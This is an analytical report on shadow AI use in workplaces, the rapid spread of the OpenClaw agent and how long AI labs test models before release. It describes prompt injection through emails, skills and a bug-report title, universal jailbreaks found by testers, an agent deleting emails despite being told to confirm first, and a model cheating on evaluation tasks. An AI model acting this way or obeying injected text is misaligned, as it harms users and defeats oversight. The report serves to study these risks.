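AI can also mislead people, and the spreadsheet is the best precedent for this. A spreadsheet gives a precise figure whether or not the formula is right, and its users tend to be overconfident. But an auditor can find the faulty formula and correct it once, whereas a chatbot's answer contains no formula to inspect and may be different when someone asks the same question tomorrow. Companies still struggle to check spreadsheets after more than 40 years, so they should not expect an approved-tools list to solve the problem of mistaken AI advice.

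An AI agent can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, a danger that personal computers, employees' phones and cloud services did not pose to the same degree. Remotely erasing a lost phone protects the files on it, but it cannot recall an email that an agent has sent to a client or reverse a payment.

AI models can also change faster than phones did. Apple released a new iPhone about once a year, so a security department could test one before the next arrived. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it within a week, or overnight, without its customers installing anything. After a nine-month review, the hospital might approve a chatbot whose underlying model had changed several times since the tests. Rules about data would still apply to the new model, but the results of tests on the old one might not.

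The precedents moderately support claim (a), that uptake precedes the institution's review. This has happened with several generations of technology, when people could get a tool cheaply and the institution did not control access. How often it happens is unknown. The precedents support claim (c) more strongly, because employers approved computers and spreadsheet programs and then, for decades, failed to check much of the work people did with them. They offer little support for claim (b). Apple added safeguards to win business customers, and the FDA's long delay with e-cigarettes began with a dispute over its legal powers.

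## Whether workers use AI before their employers approve it

The histories of computers, phones and cloud services could not show how often use comes before review, because they mostly left out employers that acted before their workers did. Surveys of workers include those employers, and researchers have asked people in the same questionnaire whether they use AI and what their employer has done about it. But they rarely asked for dates, and most asked whether the employer had adopted or provided a tool, not whether it had reviewed one.

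### Public employees and German workers

For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, a team mostly from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025. In every region, more respondents had used generative AI at work than said their organisation had adopted AI.

| Region | Respondents | Had used generative AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI | Had used it without adoption |
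|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% | at least 46% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% | at least 38% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% | at least 33% or so |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% | at least 19% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. In the EU sample, 19% of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. Even if all of them had used generative AI, at least another 46% of respondents had used it in an organisation that, as far as they knew, had not adopted any AI. The gap was widest in EU education, where 86% had used AI of any kind, not only generative AI, and 22% said their organisation had adopted it, which puts the minimum at 64%.

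These people started using AI before their organisation adopted it, but the organisation may already have reviewed it. An organisation can examine ChatGPT and reject it, or let staff use it without adopting anything. The survey may also overstate the gap in the EU. The team recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, asked its questions only in English and did not weight the answers. German or Polish civil servants who take paid surveys in English are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

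Official guidance sometimes comes first but doesn't reach the people using AI. The British government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, 14 months before the survey, but only 8% of British respondents said they knew of it. Among American respondents, 9% also said they knew of it, which suggests that some respondents claimed to know documents they had never seen.

The best sample comes from Germany. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), Arntz, Baum and colleagues drew a random sample of employees from official records and obtained 9,410 usable interviews between July and December 2024. They weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, skill and firm size. They found that 64% of employees used AI at work, though only 20% used it often. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their most important AI application, so for roughly 43% of all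 employees, the employer had not introduced the main AI tool they used.

Arntz and colleagues call this use informal, but the employer may have approved the tool, tolerated it or never heard of it. Their definition of AI also includes the translation program DeepL and voice assistants such as Siri, which few employers would think to review. Only a tenth of the people they sampled took part.

Informal users also used AI less often. In Germany, 23% of them worked with it often or always, compared with 45% of those whose employer had introduced their main tool. A worker can leak a file even with light use, but reliance on mistaken answers grows with repeated use. An employer worried about reliance should therefore also check how staff use its approved tools.

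### Employees who don't know the rules

KPMG (2025) and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of the employees who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided and 18% paid for public tools themselves. People could choose more than one answer, but 58% did not report using any employer-provided tool.

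Much of this use was neither clearly approved nor clearly forbidden. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and nearly one in five did not know. Of the users, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports a much smaller survey of one software organisation, in which 41 of 65 respondents knew of no AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew and followed it. The organisation may well have had a policy that most respondents had missed.

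The Melbourne study also contains evidence against a lasting gap. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI for work rose from 54% to 67%. The share who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, overtaking the share who used it themselves.

Employers may have caught up, as they did with personal computers. But the researchers asked to what extent "AI is used in the organization you work for", and someone whose colleagues all use ChatGPT on private accounts could reasonably answer that it is used a great deal. Far fewer people said yes in the public-sector survey, which asked about adoption. The 2022 figures come from around the time of ChatGPT's release, so they must mostly describe older kinds of AI.

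### Why estimates of shadow AI run from 27% to 71%

Companies that sell software or security have published most of the well-known figures for shadow AI. The lowest is 27%, the share of employees in 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) who had used AI applications that their company had not bought or approved. A survey by the technology news site Cybernews found 59%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. The highest is 71%, from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. A survey by the computer maker Lenovo, reported in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, gives only a range.

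| Survey | What it counted | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Had ever used an AI application the company had not bought or approved | 5,200 office workers, 37% of them in IT or security | 27% |
| Lenovo, in HRD | Used AI without the IT department's oversight | 6,000 full-time staff of large organisations in 12 countries | 20–33% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Used AI tools the company had not formally approved | More than 1,000 American employees | 59% |
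| Microsoft | Used an unapproved consumer AI tool every week | 2,003 British employees | 51% |
| Microsoft | Had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool | The same 2,003 | 71% |

Part of the spread comes from how often someone must use the tools to be counted. Microsoft's figure falls by 20 percentage points when it counts only weekly users. But 1Password counted anyone who had ever used an unapproved application, and its figure is still the lowest in the table, so the surveys must differ in other ways too.

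Survey respondents can mean different things by "approved". In 1Password's survey, 30% of respondents said their company encouraged them to experiment with generative AI for any task, and they would consider hardly any chatbot unapproved. An employee who thinks a tool is approved only after the security department has signed a contract would call most chatbots unapproved. The market-research firm IDC (2025) avoided the word "approved" in its survey, which found that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, and another 17% used tools they paid for themselves.

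Some figures are percentages of AI users rather than of all employees. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which "78% of AI users are bringing their own AI tools to work". In that study, 75% of office workers used AI, so the 78% amounts to about 59% of all the office workers.

The sponsors also benefit if employers worry about shadow AI. 1Password makes software that controls what employees can log in to, and Microsoft sells Copilot, an approved alternative. Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* shows that the publicity for the Cybernews survey quoted a manager at nexos.ai, which sells companies an AI platform. But these interests don't explain why the figures differ so much, since 1Password has as much reason as Microsoft to want a large number.

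The most quoted comparison between workers and firms comes from Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It found that employees used personal AI tools at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, according to *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025). *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders they met at industry conferences. The sample of organisations was not random, and even a random sample of 52 would leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 40%.

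Even if the 90% figure were exact, it would be a poor measure of how many employees use AI, because a single user is enough for a company to count as having shadow AI. If each employee has a 5% chance of using a personal chatbot for work, a company with 50 employees has a 92% chance of having at least one user, by the formula given earlier for spreadsheet errors.

### Managers who know, and executives who do it themselves

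In the Cybernews survey, three quarters of users of unapproved tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them. Of those who did, 57% said their direct manager knew about the tools and supported their use. Only 10% of all employees said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI. Since 59% used it, at least five in six users were not knowingly breaking a strict ban.

A manager can support the use of an AI tool without reviewing it. A sales manager who tells staff to use whatever chatbot they like has probably not read the provider's terms for storing customer data. These cases therefore still support claim (a), that uptake precedes the institution's review. But "bottom-up" describes them less well, because the manager may have suggested the tool, as Ms Wu's managers reportedly did.

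In the Cybernews figures, 93% of executives and senior managers reported using unapproved AI, compared with 73% of other managers and 62% of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. TechCentral.ie says a report by the security company UpGuard found that executives were the most likely to use unapproved AI regularly, but that middle managers and junior staff were the most likely to use it at all.

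Executives may report more unapproved use because they use AI more overall. Makridis analysed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI several times a week, compared with just over 20% of staff who managed nobody. Those figures include approved tools.

Makridis also found that employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for age, education and similar traits. He suggests that employees infer the strategy more from how their managers behave than from formal policy. If so, seeing an executive use an unapproved chatbot may influence staff more than a written policy against it. But the link could also run the other way, since people who use AI a lot are more likely to notice their employer's plans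 for it.

### Doctors and general-purpose chatbots

If the need for safety slows AI down, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, unapproved use should be rarer in medicine than in ordinary offices, or largely confined to harmless tasks. Everyone in the public-sector survey answered the same questions, so we can compare professions. The table below shows the minimum share of respondents who had used AI of any kind without their organisation adopting it.

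| Region | Healthcare | Education | All public employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 54% | 64% | 55% |
| United States | 37% | 51% | 42% |
| South Africa | 29% | 45% | about 40% |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 43% | 25% |

Health workers were less likely than teachers to use unapproved AI in every region, but in the EU they were as likely to use it as public employees in general. The EU figure is based on only about 90 health workers, and in every region the category includes administrators as well as doctors and nurses. Some workers in every profession used unapproved AI, even where the work was dangerous.

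In January 2025, Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) for *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025). A quarter had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from a fifth a year earlier, and 71% of those users had used ChatGPT. Only 11% of all respondents said their employer had encouraged them to use such tools, 3% said their employer had prohibited the tools, and 95% had received no training.

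The most common use was writing up appointments. Of the 249 users, 67 (7% of all GPs surveyed) had asked for possible diagnoses and 61 (6%) for treatment options. These figures include anyone who had done this even once, so regular use must be rarer. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will be adopted slowly for the riskiest decisions, and the public-sector survey, in which dealing directly with the public was the least common use of generative AI in every profession.

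A larger survey later in 2025, by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, recorded where GPs got their AI tools. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that 13% of GPs used only tools from their practice, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. In total, 17% used a tool their practice had provided and 15% used one they had found themselves.

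Even for these GPs, it is not always clear whose approval was missing. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 44% of respondents were partners or principals, who run the practice and so have no employer to ask before trying ChatGPT. Patients may still expect somebody to have checked where their records go.

American figures are similar. In the Wolters Kluwer Health survey described earlier, 17% of health workers had used an unapproved tool. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* adds that the share was lower among doctors (15%) than administrators (19%).

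These rates are well below the 59% and 71% for employees in general, but differences in wording may explain much of the gap. Health workers look fairly typical when compared with other employees within a single survey, which is a more reliable comparison. Some doctors adopt AI before a review, but most of them seem not to use it for diagnosis or treatment.

Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, suggest why doctors, a cautious profession, use AI before their employers approve it. Doctors have long prescribed drugs for conditions not listed on the label when they thought the evidence was good enough. They also photographed wounds on their own phones and shared the pictures in messaging apps before hospitals had a secure system for it. A doctor used to making such judgements about drugs may feel equally entitled to make them about software.

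### Evidence of harm

The Samsung leak of 2023 is still the best-known case. It happened within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had a rule about chatbots or had approved one. It shows that a leak can happen very early, but it isn't evidence of how often leaks happen now.

The $670,000 in IBM's 2025 breach study, described earlier, is the difference in breach costs between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and others, but Journal of Accountancy reports it as the extra cost of a breach that shadow AI caused. An employer cannot use the figure to work out the cost of one employee's upload. IBM, which sells security services, also studies only organisations that have had a breach, so its finding that shadow AI had led to a breach at one in five does not apply to organisations in general.

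In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees who used AI had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public tool, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures include people who had done so only rarely. The researchers did not ask how much harm the mistakes did, or whether an approved tool had caused them. Two thirds of users had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, which is equally dangerous whether or not the employer has approved the tool.

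Uploading data also doesn't always cause harm. If a chatbot's owner stores a customer list securely and nobody else ever sees it, the employer has lost control of the list but the customers may suffer no harm. The surveys are a good measure of how many uploads happen, but they can't show how many led to harm.

### Bans and approved tools

Two surveys suggest that bans backfire. In the Melbourne study, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI admitted to breaking rules, for example by uploading sensitive information, compared with 56% of those whose employer had a policy guiding its use and 33% of those whose employer had no policy. KPMG concludes that outright bans may be ineffective.

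The figures leave out everyone who obeyed the ban and stopped using AI, so they do not support that conclusion. At a firm of 100 employees without a ban, for example, 60 might use AI and a third of them, 20, break a confidentiality rule. At a firm of the same size with a ban, 15 might use AI and two thirds of them, ten, admit to breaking rules. Rule-breaking is twice as common among AI users at the second firm, but half as many people do it. A ban also makes ordinary AI use a breach of the rules.

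Blease and colleagues likewise found more use of generative AI among GPs whose employer had prohibited it, but only 35 GPs reported a prohibition. A practice may have banned the tools because its doctors were already using them, and a doctor who uses ChatGPT is more likely to have learned of the employer's rule.

Some evidence suggests that bans deter people. In the Melbourne study, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of those (about 4% of all employees) gave as one reason that AI tools were not approved or allowed. The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI credited an early and thorough block. These numbers are small, and neither finding shows what would happen if an employer banned a chatbot that half its staff already depended on.

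Approved tools have a better record, but some unapproved use continues alongside them. Only 28% of the British employees in Microsoft's survey said they used unapproved tools because their company did not provide an approved one, while 41% said they used what they were used to in their private lives. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only a third found that those tools fully met their needs. Among the Australian operators, Copilot likewise reduced the use of public chatbots without ending it.

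Supplying an approved tool may also increase total AI use. Arntz and colleagues found that employees used AI more when their employer had introduced their main AI tool, even compared with others in the same occupation and industry. An employer that provides a chatbot may therefore have fewer leaks through private accounts but more people relying on AI's mistakes.

Warning employees about the risks of AI tools may not help much. *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces* reports that 89% of employees in the Cybernews survey said they understood those risks. UpGuard found that employees used unapproved tools because they thought they knew enough to manage the risks, so training that mainly makes people more confident could increase unapproved use.

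None of these surveys followed the same workplace before and after it banned AI tools or introduced an approved one. A large employer could cheaply test the effect of an approved chatbot by giving it to half its departments, chosen at random, and comparing how much data each half sends to public chatbots. This would miss staff who used their own phones, but the employer could ask about phone use in an anonymous questionnaire.

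Patient distrust is another reason for hospitals not to approve tools merely to keep up with their doctors. Rader and Brownstein describe the Federated Data Platform, a system for managing patient data that England's NHS bought from the American company Palantir. The NHS says the system has helped it treat about 110,000 more patients in operating theatres, but some 60,000 people withdrew their records over about four months in 2026. Rader and Brownstein conclude that hospitals need to review tools faster and also explain their decisions to patients, because even an approved tool can fail if patients distrust it.

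## OpenClaw, an agent that spread within weeks

The surveys of workers mostly concern chatbots, which leave people to act on the answers. OpenClaw is an AI agent, so it can act on its own. It is free, and its code is public. People install it on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server, connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and send it instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another messaging app. With their permission, it can read and send their email, change files, browse the web and run commands. Add-ons called skills, which anyone can write, connect it to other programs.

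### From weekend project to state restrictions

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the agent in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). He called it a weekend project. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes his warning that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installation screen carried warnings too. About two months after the release, the project had more than 100,000 stars (similar to "likes") on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also drew two million visitors in one week.

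Steinberger first called the agent Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name's resemblance to Claude. A few days later he renamed it OpenClaw.

Security researchers found serious flaws during the same days. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, lists four discoveries between 25 January and 3 February. The first was that hundreds of users had left their agent's control panel open to the internet, where strangers could get the passwords to the users' other accounts. Researchers then showed that an attacker could take over an agent through a poisoned skill, a malicious link or instructions hidden in a web page. The project's developers had fixed the link flaw on 29 January, but Techzine reports that most installations researchers found were still running older versions.

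The first company warnings also came in late January, and in February Wired reported several bans. Meanwhile OpenAI hired Steinberger.

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal, so the authorities evidently expected that staff had already installed it. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that the ban also covered certain employees' personal phones on the company's network.

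Companies and local governments also drove the Chinese craze. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw AI agent craze sweeps China as authorities seek to clamp down* describes hundreds of people gathering at the offices of the technology company Tencent for help with installation. Cloud companies sold versions that needed no setup, and some local governments offered subsidies to companies with approved OpenClaw projects. Even so, the notices came only about six weeks after the January surge, whereas American officials had taken 22 months to recommend rules for the IBM PC.

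### How fast it spread

TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that Bitsight, the security company where Cruz works, observed 679 installations exposed to the internet on 27 January and 31,674 by 8 February. That is a 47-fold increase in 12 days, with the number doubling about every 2.2 days on average.

But the two figures measure different things. The first is the number Bitsight found on one day. Cruz explains that the second is a running total of every distinct installation seen on any day from 27 January to 8 February, including those that had since gone offline. People were constantly starting and deleting test copies, which inflates the total. If 5,000 installations were online every day and new ones replaced half of them each night, the running total would reach 35,000 by 8 February even though the number online never grew.

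Better scanning explains a smaller part of the rise. Bitsight's general scanner, which is slow to cover the whole internet, found about 350 installations on 27 January. That day the company started a dedicated daily scan, which found roughly twice as many. The switch therefore exaggerates growth between early and late January. It doesn't explain the rise from 679 to 31,674, because both figures come from the new scan.

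An independent count suggests that the surge was real. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that exposed installations rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, reaching the higher figure on 31 January. If those counts are comparable, the number doubled every 1.6 days or faster. A security team that began a one-week review at the start of the surge would have finished with about 20 times as many installations online.

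OpenClaw could not have kept doubling every 2.2 days, because it would have had more installations than there are people on Earth before the end of March. The highest count from late March, which *ASTELD* (2026) cites, is about 500,000. Even if that count is right, installations doubled only about every 12 days on average between 8 February and late March.

Later counts also differ too much to support a precise rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, put the company's figure at more than 135,000 and noted that this was far above counts reported the same day. A jump that large within a day probably reflects what the scan caught more than how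 many people had installed the agent.

None of these figures measures the number of users. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and scanners cannot detect installations left that way. But one person may run several copies, and SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. Exposed installations also aren't necessarily open to everyone, since most of those Censys found required an access token, a kind of password. However, Cruz found that the software would accept the single letter "a" as a token.

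### A tested model in an untested agent

The companies that made the models used in OpenClaw had tested them before release. Steinberger wrote the software that lets a model act, strangers wrote the skills, and each user decided which files and accounts the agent could access. People were giving models control of their computers in combinations that nobody had examined, which makes OpenClaw the clearest example of claim (c), that uptake leads people to use released models in ways no review covered.

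Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and the ability to send messages out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that handles email needs all three. A stranger can then send an email telling the agent to forward the owner's files, and the agent may obey because the model receives both the owner's orders and the stranger's email as text. This theft fails if any one of the three is missing, so a reviewer who checked each permission separately might find nothing wrong.

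*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents, running 205 simulated attacks on OpenClaw and five Chinese products based on it, with several models. One of the products was Moonshot's KimiClaw. When both OpenClaw and KimiClaw used the same Moonshot model, attempts to spread from one computer to others on its network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. Each percentage probably comes from only a dozen attempts, but the gap is wide, and the model cannot explain it.

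The choice of model mattered too. In OpenClaw, a small OpenAI model never carried out the simulated data thefts, while Moonshot's model sometimes did. A developer's tests of its model are therefore still useful for choosing an agent, but they cannot show that the agent is safe.

Nobody can test every possible agent. In early February, researchers at Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry, about 12% of the total, which implies that the registry held about 2,800 skills. Those 2,800 skills can form almost four million pairs, and agents also differ in their models and permissions. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed the code. OpenClaw has since added automatic security scanning.

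A reviewer can instead test limits that apply whatever the user combines. For example, the software around the model can block any deletion until the owner approves it. That is different from asking the model to wait for approval, since the model may not wait.

Many of OpenClaw's weaknesses were ordinary. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists exposed services, weak logins and leaked passwords. It argues that these problems come from how people deploy software, and that they are worse with an agent because it can immediately use whatever access it has. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 180 confirmed security reports from the project's code repository and 162 Reddit posts by users, and matched the problems they described to 59 types in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. If asked to look, an employer's security team would have recognised most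 of these without any knowledge of language models.

### Documented harm and feared harm

The best-known accident happened to Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In late February she said she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it then deleted hundreds of her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

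Criminals did more deliberate damage. The malicious skills that Koi found posed as productivity and cryptocurrency tools and installed programs that stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. TechTarget doesn't report how many victims there were. In another attack, someone hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The makers' own AI system read it, and after further steps by the attacker, an official Cline update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. These installations weren't individual uptake, since the owners hadn't chosen them. Krebs on Security doesn't report what those copies went on to do.

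SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations it found, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches. That doesn't establish that OpenClaw caused any of the breaches, because a careless owner may already have had a badly protected server.

Much of the alarm was about attacks researchers had only demonstrated. MITRE marks most of the techniques on its list as "demonstrated". It marks poisoned add-ons and data theft through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning attackers have used them, though not necessarily against OpenClaw. Executives mainly feared that an employee's agent would expose company systems and client data. Krebs on Security, MITRE and TechTarget describe no such case.

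Such a theft might be hard to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, points out that an intruder who controls an agent can send data out through the agent's usual connections, where it looks like normal traffic.

### Bans that came before use

On 26 January, Jason Grad, the chief executive of Massive, which provides internet proxy tools, warned his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. He described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second". Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report in which Grad said he gave the warning before any of his employees had installed the agent.

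At Valere, another technology company, an employee suggested OpenClaw on 29 January in an internal channel for new tools. The company's president quickly banned it. A week later Valere let its research team try it on an old computer, and the team recommended restricting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel. The chief executive then gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make the agent secure enough for business.

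Massive and Valere both treated a provisional ban as a separate step from a review. A full review of OpenClaw could not have kept up with a twentyfold rise in a week, but a ban takes only one message, and it gives the reviewers time if people obey it. Both companies are counterexamples to claim (a), that uptake precedes the institution's review. Valere is the stronger one because the employee asked before installing anything.

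But they may not be typical. Technology companies hear of new tools early, and Grad could easily speak to all 20 of his staff. An employer that didn't know its staff were using OpenClaw would have had nothing to tell Wired. Some accounts also overstate how far the bans went. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent. But the Wired report describes one Meta executive telling his own team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

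In TechTarget, the security consultant Matthew Smith advises against outright bans because employees are already experimenting. That objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a 60-day pause. But an employer can enforce either only on its own equipment and accounts. Cruz warns that people may connect an agent on a private computer to their work email, and the company's security software may never detect that computer.

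### Hobbyists as the first testers

In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said it was good that hobbyists tried OpenClaw first, because people would learn a lot from them before any large company used such an agent. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, also expected large companies to adopt it much more slowly. Shea-Blymyer's argument resembles OpenAI's argument for learning from use, except that no developer could control who took part.

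The early users exposed flaws quickly, and the project fixed some within days. The fixes reached users more slowly, and Steinberger could not make anyone install a new version. SecurityScorecard found that 63% of the installations it observed were vulnerable. Cruz saw people still installing Moltbot after OpenClaw had replaced it, even though Moltbot could run without a password.

It is also unclear how far the experiment stayed among hobbyists. Bitsight traced some early installations to organisations in healthcare, finance and government. Its later count, *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, found that 94% of the installations it could assign to an industry belonged to technology companies. Many of those companies only rent out the servers, so the figure is weak evidence of who was using the agent. A hobbyist who connects an agent to a mailbox also exposes the people who wrote the emails,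 without their consent.

Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* that interest had fallen well below its March peak by the end of August. Version 2.0, released that month, added stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, different permissions for different users, approval controls and audit records. Employers had lacked these kinds of control in January. Franzen cautions that they may not be on by default, so an employer that approves the new version still has to check how each team has set it up.

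A foundation now looks after OpenClaw's code, with Microsoft, NVIDIA and the University of Michigan as partners, according to Techstrong TV's *OpenClaw Gets a Foundation*. In November the foundation published ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks that tests models together with the software that lets them act. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents using the leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten tasks.

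## Whether demand shortens testing by laboratories and governments

OpenClaw's maker put a weekend project online and left the public to find its faults. The companies that made the models it ran on do test them before release. Claim (b) is that these companies, or their governments, test for less time when they expect many users. To check this, we need to know how long the tests lasted and why they lasted that long.

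### OpenAI's short tests in 2024 and 2025

The best-documented case of hurried testing is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. In a Washington Post report, republished in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's safety staff were pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date. The company invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began, and testers then completed them in one week.

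A representative of the team responsible said that the week was long enough, though he acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Under this plan, the results could have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. Outside experts had also started testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release.

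The report doesn't explain why the leaders wanted a launch in May. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, a safety leader who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both men blamed commercial priorities, which could mean demand from users, competition from rivals or pressure from investors.

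In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI had recently given some testers just days for safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had days with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said that it had run some of its most demanding tests, which retrain a model to bring out dangerous skills, only on older and weaker models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems said that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

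Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing its safety report. Publishing the report late was a failure of transparency, but OpenAI may have finished the tests before the launch.

The drop in testing time from six months to a few days seems to fit claim (b). OpenAI's testers started on GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed, and by April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million users. But by then OpenAI also had stronger rivals and better automated tests, which could also explain the drop.

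GPT-5, the next big release, fits the claim poorly. METR had access to it for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Few ChatGPT users had chosen thinking models such as o3, whereas GPT-5 was meant for every user. If expected uptake determined how long testers had, they should have had less time with GPT-5 than with o3. The comparison is rough because the Financial Times and METR may describe different testers.

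### How long testers had in 2026

Developers describe their tests in a "system card", a report published with a new model, but often leave out the dates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does report that four private firms began attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 3 June. OpenAI released the models to a few customers on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, so the firms had 23 days before the first release and 36 before the second.

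The firms mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before it launched the model publicly. Britain's AI Security Institute ran several rounds of its own testing and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but at launch the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

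METR (2026) tested Sol, the most capable of the three models. It describes its access in detail but doesn't say how long that access lasted. METR normally estimates how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust. It also wanted to know whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring. It concluded that outsiders cannot establish this in an ordinary pre-release test, however much time they have, without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

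In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, but it doesn't give dates. Two thousand hours could be 50 people working for one week or ten people working for five, so we can't work out from the total how long the testing lasted.

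The British institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. All these models were for general use, so expected audience size doesn't easily explain why testers had only days with Opus 4.6 and weeks with others. A better explanation may be that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were much better at hacking than earlier models, and the companies were more worried about them.

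### Anthropic's hold, release and withdrawal

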